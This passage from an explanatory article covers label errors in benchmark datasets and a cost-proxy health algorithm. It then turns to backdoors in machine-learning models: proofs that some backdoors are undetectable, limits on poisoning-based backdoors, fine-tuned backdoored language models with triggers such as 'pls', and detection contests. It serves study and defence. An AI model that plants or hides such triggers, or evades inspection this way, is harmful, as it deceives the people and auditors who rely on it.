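All of these models were overconfident, whereas Khan and Misri's model became underconfident when they added random errors. Some of the overconfidence comes from the unfamiliar documents rather than the labels, which is why ResNet-50 remains 17.7 points overconfident after the correction. But the correction did narrow the gap for all three models, because it raised accuracy more than confidence. (It also removed about 7% of the training pages, those without a usable category, so the two versions differ in more than their labels.)

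Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of them, while the versions trained on corrected labels recognised 93%. This failure was hard to see on RVL-CDIP's own test set, where correcting the labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with about 14 points on the newer documents.

The models were more confident on documents outside the 16 categories after training on the corrected labels. Larson and Leach collected 2,915 such documents, including sheet music and court filings. ResNet-50's mean confidence on them rose from 85.8% to 87.6%, and mean confidence also rose for the other eight models compared.

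### ImageNet and the images that every model gets wrong

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten widely used test sets and showed that label errors can change which model ranks higher. One of the best-studied cases is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its 50,000 validation images are a standard test of image recognition.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

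Models repeat many of these errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 public classifiers against the new labels. On the wrongly labelled images, the median classifier gave the wrong recorded class 47% of the time, which chance cannot explain with 1,000 classes to choose from. The training labels probably contain many of the same mistakes, but some images must also resemble the class they were wrongly given. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper.

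Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, with GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. On single-class images where the old and new labels agree, EVA-02 was right 96.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 80.9%. Where the labels disagree, GPT-5.4 did better, at 46.1% to EVA-02's 35.6%. This is again what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's errors along with its classes. However, in a later round of checking, the annotators could see suggestions from other general-purpose models, which may have biased the new labels towards answers that GPT-5.4 would also give.

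Label errors that models do not repeat instead make good models look worse. Guo found 1,892 images for which no classifier in a group of 66, all trained on ImageNet's labels, predicted the given label. When these images were annotated again, 61% of those with a clear new annotation had a wrong original label. This is a problem for benchmarks that developers make difficult by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong. About half the images in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, come from ImageNet, and for 32% of those, none of the accepted answers is correct.

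Guo then corrected the answers for a sample of 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, partly with the help of two AI models. The best classifier's accuracy rose by 10.5 points, but the ranking of the 103 classifiers changed little. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, was 0.90 between the old and new rankings, so about one pair in twenty switched places. The order of the best classifiers could still be unreliable, because the 103 classifiers vary widely in quality and most pairs are too far apart to switch easily.

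The 10.5-point rise also depends on lenient marking, which added the correct classes to the accepted answers but kept the old ones. On the images from ImageNet, Guo tried strict marking, which gave credit only for classes that are in the picture, and the best classifier's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes. Strict marking therefore changed the result for almost a fifth of its answers. The nearly unchanged accuracy gives little information about which answers are right, which is what someone relying on a confident answer needs to know.

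### A hidden test set that may share the errors

Organisers of some benchmarks keep the test answers secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to them, but those answers may still contain the same kinds of mistakes as the public ones. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-English questions into database queries. The systems write queries rather than choose among fixed classes, but the reference answers used to score them can be wrong in the same way as labels.

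Zhou and colleagues had four language models answer each public question and trained a detector for wrong reference answers on the pattern of the models' agreements and disagreements. After correcting for the detector's own error rates, they estimated that 37% of the public reference answers were wrong in BIRD and 27% in Spider, an older benchmark. They calculated that, with so many errors, two systems less than about 5 points apart on BIRD's public questions cannot be reliably ranked. The top system led each of the next 20 by less than that.

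If the hidden test set were clean, many systems that score close together on the public set should rank in a different order on the hidden one. Zhou and colleagues expected a Kendall's tau of 0.41 between the two rankings of the top 30 systems, but it was 0.664. Shared errors would explain this, because a system that gains from a mistake in the public set would gain from the same kind of mistake in the hidden set.

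This is fairly weak evidence, though. The expected value of 0.41 assumes the worst case for how much the wrong answers disturb the public ranking, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated this effect. If they did, the two rankings would agree more closely than 0.41 even if the test set had no wrong answers. Only someone with access to the hidden answers could check them and settle the question.

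### When the auditors disagree

All of these audits compare old labels with new ones, and the new ones contain errors too. Larson and Leach measured agreement among their annotators on 1,500 pages and got a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also note that another team might distinguish letters from memos differently, and this distinction accounts for more of the errors they found than any other. However, the project lead rechecked only a sample of the labels that the volunteers accepted, so the true error rate by their own criteria is probably above 10.5%.

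People have fully relabelled ImageNet twice. Using the labels from Volkov and colleagues, Guo counts 11.1% of the original labels as wrong, slightly fewer than Volkov and colleagues do, because they treat unclear images and duplicate classes differently. The figure is 15.7% with an earlier set of labels from 2020. The two sets differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. A model that always gave the original label would be 88.9% accurate by the Volkov labels and 84.3% accurate by the 2020 labels, so whether its confidence was within two or three points of its accuracy would depend on which labels the evaluator used.

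Estimates of the error rate vary far more for BIRD. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier audits that found errors in 6.9% and 50.1% of the public questions they examined. These figures differ partly because the auditors defined errors differently. Zhou and colleagues found 68 errors in their own random sample of 200 questions, and 47 of these remained after the organisers' experts had revised the dataset.

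Using models to help check labels does not easily solve the problem. Volkov and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which they showed annotators difficult images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. The annotators adopted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time and otherwise kept their own. A model trained on the suspect labels is even less reliable for this purpose. Confident learning, which uses a trained model's predictions to flag implausible labels, caught less than a quarter of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP's test set.

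Relabelling also cannot show why a label is wrong. A memo labelled as a letter looks the same whether someone mislabelled it deliberately or by mistake.

### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Sometimes each label accurately records something other than what the user cares about, so a check of the labels would find nothing wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and medical appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

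The algorithm gave each patient a risk score rather than a class, but cut-offs turned the scores into decisions. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctor for consideration. The purpose was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, which is easier to measure.

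Cost depends on both illness and access to care. Because Black patients had less access, health systems spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. Low cost could therefore mean good health or poor access, and the algorithm had no label that distinguished the two.

Obermeyer and colleagues test whether a score $R$ means the same thing for white patients ($W$) and Black patients ($B$) with the condition

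$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B],$$

where $E$ stands for the average and $Y$ for the outcome of interest. The condition can hold when $Y$ is cost and fail when $Y$ is health. As an invented example, suppose that a health system spends \$3,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in one group and \$2,400 in another. The algorithm predicts \$12,000 for a patient from each group, and on average the bills confirm both predictions. The score is perfectly calibrated to cost, but the first patient has four chronic conditions and the second has five.

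Testing the algorithm on more bills would only make it seem to work, because the new bills reflect the same unequal spending. A better model would not help either, because predicting cost more accurately would reproduce that inequality more closely. The hospital ward whose "fluid" reports all became "no fluid" posed a similar problem. A radiologist could have found those errors by looking at the scans again, but an auditor who checked every recorded cost against the original bill could find no errors.

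Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could link the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

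The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, because it includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. If poor access to care also left more illness undiagnosed among Black patients, the real difference in health at the same score was larger than 26.3%.

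## Proven limits on finding corruption in a finished model

An auditor who has the training data can recheck its labels, but a buyer often gets only the finished classifier. The buyer can query it (black-box access) and perhaps also read its weights (white-box access). How much this can reveal depends on the task, and discussions of backdoors often confuse four of them. Take the office door camera that identifies anyone wearing certain sunglasses as the manager:

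| Task | What the inspector achieves |
|---|---|
| Detecting the corruption | Knows that the camera has a backdoor, though perhaps not what activates it |
| Finding one trigger | Has one pair of sunglasses that works |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | Can tell for any picture whether it would activate the backdoor |
| Removing the behaviour | Has a camera without the backdoor, perhaps without ever knowing that there was one |

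Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Blocking one pair of sunglasses does little if a thousand similar pairs also fool the camera. Finding a picture that fools the camera doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because small changes to an input can also fool honestly trained classifiers.

### What random tests can prove

If a classifier has an error rate $p$ on some kind of input, the probability that it passes $n$ random tests on such inputs without an error is $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An evaluator who sees no errors in $n$ tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$, which is 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

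Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that a drug may still cause a side effect that didn't appear in its trial, and that the rule can also be used for subgroups. If 150 of the 10,000 test scans came from the intensive-care ward, the limit for that ward is 3/150, or 2%. If none came from the ward, the test gives no limit for it.

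Most classifiers make some errors in 10,000 tests, but an evaluator can still apply the rule to one kind of error, such as identifying a stranger as the manager. Suppose one visitor in a million wears the attacker's sunglasses. A random sample of 10,000 visitors has a 99% chance of including no one wearing them, and the evaluator would need about three million visitors for a 95% chance of including at least one.

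The 0.03% limit would still be correct for ordinary visitors, but it would not apply to an attacker who deliberately wears the sunglasses, for whom the error rate could be 100%.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases an inspector cannot detect a backdoor even by choosing tests cleverly or studying the weights. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

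They define "undetectable" by comparison with an honest training procedure. Let $h$ be a model from the honest procedure, $\tilde{h}$ a model from the attacker's procedure, and $A$ any efficient inspection method, which answers 1 if it judges a model to have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such $A$, the difference

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, which plays the same role as the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter. An inspection that flags 90% of the models with such a backdoor would therefore also flag about 90% of the honest ones. Measuring accuracy or calibration on a test set is an efficient inspection too, so neither can expose the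 backdoor.

For any training procedure, an attacker can produce models with a backdoor that no efficient series of black-box queries can detect. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

Without the attacker's secret key, even someone who reads the whole model cannot efficiently find any input on which this backdoor changes the original model's output. They may well notice the backdoor, and may even know its rule and be able to recognise a trigger when one arrives, but they still cannot efficiently make one.

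The white-box result is narrower, covering only networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and whose training adjusts only the output weights. For two types of such networks, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspection can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that several newer encryption methods share. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data, a problem called sparse principal component analysis. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends results of this kind to a class of deeper networks.

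In all of these results the attacker controls the training process, not just some labels. For the black-box result, the attacker can alter a finished model directly. For the white-box result, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. Every training label could be correct, so even a page-by-page audit like Larson and Leach's would find nothing wrong. (A proof that the training run was honest would have to cover the random numbers too.)

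A company that trains models for others has this much control, but a spammer who mislabels emails does not. The theorems also show only that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has planted one in a commercial product.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a rule in the same way

Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because known statistical defences look for the traces that poisoning leaves. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on such backdoors, but the limit concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting the backdoor.

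Let $V(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x) = 0$ if it isn't. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if the rule $V$ affects training only through a set of labelled examples,

$$S = \{(x_1, V(x_1)), \dots, (x_m, V(x_m))\}.$$

Here the label marks whether the example teaches the planted behaviour or normal behaviour. The network's design, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The attacker may choose the source of the inputs with the rule in mind and may run the training, but the training inputs must come from the same source as the inputs used to judge whether the backdoor works.

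The attack succeeds if the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely shows the planted behaviour without one. Both conditions are necessary, because a model that always shows the planted behaviour has a perfect attack success rate but has not learned any rule. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the share of triggers that the model misses and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of other inputs on which it shows the planted behaviour.

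The main lemma says that a successful attack of this kind is also a method for learning the rule. Let $\mathrm{Train}(S)$ be the model that training produces, and let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the planted behaviour on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then the function

$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is itself a classifier for triggers. If a share $q$ of all inputs are triggers, its error rate is at most

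$$q\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-q)\,\varepsilon_0.$$

For example, if half of the inputs are triggers, and the model misses 4% of them and has false alarms on 2% of the rest, then $h_S$ is wrong at most 3% of the time.

The proof uses the poisoned model as a trigger classifier, where an input counts as a trigger if it produces the planted behaviour. The attacker's training run built this classifier from $m$ labelled examples, with no other information about which inputs are triggers. A defender therefore needs at most $m$ labelled examples from the same source, because repeating the attacker's procedure on them should work equally well. A better learning method might need fewer examples.

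When triggers are rare, a classifier can have a low overall error rate and still be useless. If one input in a million is a trigger, a classifier that always answers "no trigger" is wrong only once in a million inputs, but it misses every trigger. The defender's copy avoids this problem because it matches the attacker's model on each error rate separately, including the share of triggers missed.

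Kaneko uses the lemma to show that poisoned labels cannot create what the paper calls cryptographic asymmetry. Under this asymmetry, an attacker could efficiently install a rule from a moderate number of examples, but any efficient defender with a moderate number of labelled examples would have only a negligible chance of reconstructing it to a fixed accuracy. If the rule is efficiently learnable, the defender can learn it too, and if it isn't, the attacker's own training run will fail to install it.

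A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender who sees all the inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning each to answer triggers with a fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled examples, but trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was a trigger. This made the test harder than repeating the attacker's procedure, a case the lemma already covers.

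In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules. The simple rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The complex rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Another experiment used three published attacks, whose triggers are a type of sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 trigger examples, the results were:

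| Trigger rule | Attacker's model follows the rule | Defender reconstructs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word pattern | 90% | 88% |

All figures are accuracies, and guessing would give 50%. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the others show averages.

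The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together, as the theorem predicts. With the complex rule, Llama-3 gave the planted response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of the other inputs, so it could not tell them apart. On their training data, the four models separated triggers from other inputs with 82–87% accuracy, so they had memorised many individual labels without learning the rule. The experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning could not learn this rule. With just 16 numbers, a specialised code-breaking program might still find the secret weights.

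Kaneko also tested rules that require between one and ten fixed pieces of text to appear together. Rules with more pieces required more examples, but the attacker and the defender needed about the same number as each other. In the typical run, they reached 95% accuracy at the same sample size or one step apart, where each step roughly tripled the sample size.

### Where a defender would get the examples

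In most of these experiments the defender was given correctly labelled examples containing the trigger, but a real defender would have to find them. After a break-in, for example, an office might have only a few pictures of one stranger in sunglasses. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, so a defender who repeated their procedure would need about 250 documents containing the trigger, as well as ordinary text. A person might guess a simple trigger phrase from two or three documents, but would find it harder to guess that the trigger was a writing style.

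Kaneko tested one way to get examples without knowing the rule. Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing search program, to look for inputs that might activate the backdoor, and labeled each input with the suspect model's response. For rules with one or two pieces of text, the defender did as well with these labels as with perfect ones. With three to eight pieces, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten pieces, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

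This search started from the hostile sentence that the attacker had planted and looked for inputs that would produce it. The task is harder for an inspector who doesn't know what the planted behaviour is, or whether there is any. If the inspector does know the behaviour, they can already check a given input by running the suspect model on it and looking at the response. The theorem therefore helps mainly after someone has found triggers, when the defender wants to recognise others that follow the same rule.

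The theorem also doesn't cover data poisoning in which the attacker designs the training inputs around a secret rule, because information about the rule then reaches the model through the inputs as well as the labels. Some clean-label attacks may work this way, so the theorem may not apply to them.

### How the results fit together

The theorems may seem to contradict each other, since one says that backdoors can be undetectable and the other that a defender can reconstruct them. But they concern different attackers and different tasks:

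| How the rule enters the model | What the theorems establish |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule |
| Random numbers used in training | For certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient inspection can detect the backdoor, even with the weights and data |
| Direct changes to the finished model | For any model, no efficient series of queries can detect the backdoor |

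The case that a buyer may worry about most is one in which an attacker has poisoned some labels and the buyer has no examples of the trigger. Neither Kaneko's theorem nor the one by Goldwasser and colleagues settles whether the buyer can detect such a backdoor. Practical detectors look for these backdoors anyway, but only experiments can establish how often they find them.

Examples of the trigger can also help against an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone who has seen a single triggered input for their white-box backdoor can activate it on any other input. The black-box backdoor does not have this weakness, because examples of its triggers do not help anyone make new ones.

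A defender may also want to check a particular input before acting on the model's answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) analyse this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a normal function, receives a random trigger, and then switches to a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

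A defender can efficiently detect whether an input is a trigger if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently and the attacker has changed the answers on few enough inputs. The defender collects the suspect model's answers on small random samples of inputs, trains a new model on each sample, and has the new models vote on the input in question. Altered answers are so rare that most samples contain none, so a vote against the suspect model's answer suggests that the input is a trigger. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do much better than guessing if the attacker may use any program of moderate size.

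This agrees with Kaneko's result, because a rule that a model acquires only from its labels has to be learnable. An attacker who can write the model's function directly is not limited to learnable rules.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A buyer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor could still try to remove one by training the model further on clean data, which nearly eliminated a backdoor in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove in a 2022 paper that a malicious trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers as before and does not change at all under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

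Another method averages the model's answers over many copies of the input, each with small random changes. This works if the attacker's change is small compared with the random ones, but an attacker who knows their size can plan a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some cases a defender can provably remove every backdoor without detecting any. The paper compares this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

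The idea comes from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 312 + 455 picks a random number, say 700, and has the program compute 312 + 700, which gives 012, and 455 − 700, which gives 755. It then adds 012 and 755 to get 767, the correct answer. All three steps are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so the user repeats the calculation with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program is always wrong on 312 + 455, because the user doesn't rely on its answer for that sum.

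A defender can treat a suspect model in a similar way if the correct answers have a known structure. Suppose they are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get an answer for one input, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through it, chosen so that each point on its own is a random input. The defender extends the line through the model's answers at those two points to estimate the answer at the original input, then repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median estimate.

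An attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs can hardly influence the result, because the defender uses random points and the model is right on most of them. However, the result is less precise than the suspect model's answers. With 100 input features, those answers must usually be about 2,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wants.

Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for classifiers, which works when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the correct labels follow, for example, a shallow decision tree. It uses the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then builds a new model by estimating their effects from fresh labelled examples. The new model is practically independent of the attacker's choices. It has good overall accuracy but isn't guaranteed to be correct on every input.

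Such a defence requires that the suspect model be accurate on average, which the buyer can test, and that the correct labels have the assumed structure, which the buyer usually has to take on trust. No defence of this kind can work for every task. If the correct labels had no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the input in question, and removing the backdoor would take about as much data as training a new model.

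It is unclear whether the correct labels for chest X-rays or face pictures have a structure the defence could use. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. The method for classifiers also needs the fresh labels to be right. If they came from the hospital whose software recorded all the ward's fluid as "no fluid", the defence could remove an attacker's backdoor and still produce a model that makes the same error.

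## Contests and benchmarks for inspecting finished models

To test backdoor detectors, researchers train some models on clean data and others on poisoned data, then measure how well a detector tells them apart without seeing that data. Most detectors use either weight analysis, which examines the model's parameters, or trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

### Weight analysis

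Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, usually without running the model on any input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a simple version that uses only the last layer of an image classifier. This layer has a row of weights for each class, which it multiplies by the features from earlier layers to compute the class's logit. The office door camera identifies any face with the attacker's sunglasses as the manager, so the manager's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows and therefore tends to accumulate large positive weights. The inspector adds up each row and checks whether one total is an outlier.

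Most versions learn what an anomaly looks like from examples. The inspector collects some clean and poisoned models and summarises each layer by a few numbers, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of its weights. The summary may also include the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions. The inspector then trains an ordinary classifier to recognise poisoned models from these numbers and applies it to the suspect model.

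Once the example models exist, checking another model takes little computation. But the detector produces only a score, with no trigger for the inspector to test. It is also a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it may be confidently wrong about models unlike those examples.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that forces the model to give one particular output. For an image classifier, a typical search has four steps:

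1. The inspector takes some ordinary images and chooses a possible target class, such as the manager.
2. They add the same pattern to every image and calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the model's probability for the target class.
3. They adjust the pattern to raise this probability, and repeat until the model assigns nearly all the images to the target class. A penalty on size keeps the pattern small.
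4. They do the same for every other class and compare the patterns.

The inspector suspects a backdoor if the pattern that works for one class is much smaller than the patterns for the others. Finding a pattern that works is weak evidence by itself, because pasting a large picture of the manager over every face would fool a clean model too.

Searching for a trigger takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it produces a candidate trigger that the inspector can test on new images. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contests they ran, especially for larger models. It is harder to use on text because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts, so the search cannot simply follow the gradient.

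### The TrojAI contests

The largest tests took place in TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its evaluators built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models in total. About half the models had backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models classified images, found objects in street scenes, answered questions, detected malware or steered simulated agents. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters.

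In a typical round, the evaluators published one set of models for teams to develop their detectors on and kept two other sets secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs, which NIST ran on machines without a network connection, so no team could examine the hidden models by hand. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which allowed them to tune their detectors to the hidden test set using only their scores. The second secret set, the holdout set, let the evaluators check for this overfitting. In later rounds, the evaluators published fewer models, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned, because a real inspector may have few examples.

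The first official measure was cross-entropy, the loss that developers use to train classifiers. Early detectors were usually right when any probability above 50% counted as a positive, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor added 6.9 to its loss, while one that gave 90% added only 2.3. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and the programme eventually switched to the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so a detector with a high AUC can still be badly calibrated.

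Two of the teams that used weight analysis reported the following AUCs. The first team summarised each layer with statistics, and the second selected up to 1,000 individual weights that best separated the published models. The last column gives the best competing result that the second team cited.

| Round | Layer statistics | Individual weights | Best competing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
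| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Simulated agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | – |

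Most of these figures are high, but success in one round did not guarantee success in the next. The method based on individual weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52, close to chance, between two rounds on object detection. A competing method reached 0.93 in the second round, so the backdoors there could be detected. The drop may be due to the greater variety of triggers, which Reese and colleagues suggest as a reason why a related method also failed in that round. It may also be due to overfitting. The team chose 1,000 weights out of millions using only 121 published models, and with so few models, some weights will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance.

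Detection performance also varied with the type of attack within a single round. While preparing the Android round, the evaluators tested an existing detector, which had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of constructing the trigger.

Results also depended on how the models were trained. If an attacker fine-tunes a well-known public model, an inspector can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Models trained from scratch start from different random weights, and the order of their internal units is arbitrary, so the 500th weight in one model has no relation to the 500th in another. One team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them. For traffic-sign classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. In one comparison on fine-tuned models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81 because it discarded useful information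 about the weights' positions.

Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, at least when the task and trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model has spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. The contests provide little evidence about whether detection works on large language models. One round had 12 published models and 12 hidden ones, and if half of the hidden ones were clean, its AUC is based on only 36 pairs of a clean and a backdoored model. Reese and colleagues still conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

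In the last rounds, teams repaired models instead of judging them. Their score, called fidelity, is the share of the attack success rate that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it preserves. For example, a repair scores 0.52 if it eliminates 58% of the attack success rate and preserves 90% of the accuracy. The best score on a December 2024 leaderboard for language models was also 0.52.

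### Triggers that nobody planted

A detector can also flag a model for a weakness that arose by accident, which Reese and colleagues call a natural trojan. For example, if most cows in the training photos stand on grass, a classifier may learn to associate grass with the label "cow", and anyone could exploit this by photographing another animal in a meadow. Trigger inversion may find the shortcut, but it cannot show whether someone planted it.

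If a chest X-ray model has learned wrong labels from the intensive-care ward, a search for image changes that make it answer "no fluid" might find the typical look of a bedside scan. A hospital would want to know about this flaw even though nobody intended it, but treating every such finding as proof of sabotage would lead it to accuse many honest suppliers.

False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Detectors often reacted to ordinary misclassification or to adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool even models without backdoors. The evaluators therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, and excluded those that missed the accuracy requirement. This tested backdoor detection more clearly, but a buyer's models have not been screened this way, so detectors may well raise more false alarms in practice than in the contests.

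### When the trigger is an ordinary picture

Trigger inversion usually looks for a small pattern, but some backdoors have none. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a category of natural images outside the classifier's task. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label every picture of fruit "horse".

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for companies that train models for others. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model, specifying the training data and method. It doesn't know what the company may have added to that data. The authority trains its own reference models, typically 14 clean and 14 with semantic backdoors. It runs the same images through all the models and measures how much their logits differ. The company's model fails if its logits differ too much from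 those of the clean reference models.

Berta and colleagues measured success by adding the share of poisoned models caught to the share of clean models passed and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. On CIFAR-10 models trained to resist adversarial examples, their method scored 1, though a perfect result on 28 models is compatible with a true score of 0.80. K-Arm, a leading trigger-inversion program, scored 0 or slightly less on the same models, probably because it looks for small triggers and they had none.

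The method did less well on face recognition. It scored 0.71 when it compared the models on training images, 0.50 on test images and 0.07 on artificial images designed to resemble possible triggers. Those artificial images worked best when the company tried to evade the test, so an authority might easily choose the wrong kind of image.

The experiments also show how hard it is to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Even clean models assigned far more unrelated pictures to some classes than to others. When choosing a trigger category, Berta and colleagues excluded the one that clean models already assigned to the target class most often, because it came closest to being a natural backdoor.

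The mystery-shopping test costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. A company could also fail the test merely because it trained for less time than agreed to save money. The test works only for models trained to order. A hospital that buys a finished X-ray classifier, trained on the supplier's private data, could not build the clean reference models.

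### Searching language models for a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether an inspector can recover the triggers of backdoored language models. They released about 800 such models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, classifying harmful messages as safe, responding in a very negative tone, and disparaging one named person. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the current year and a style of slang. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

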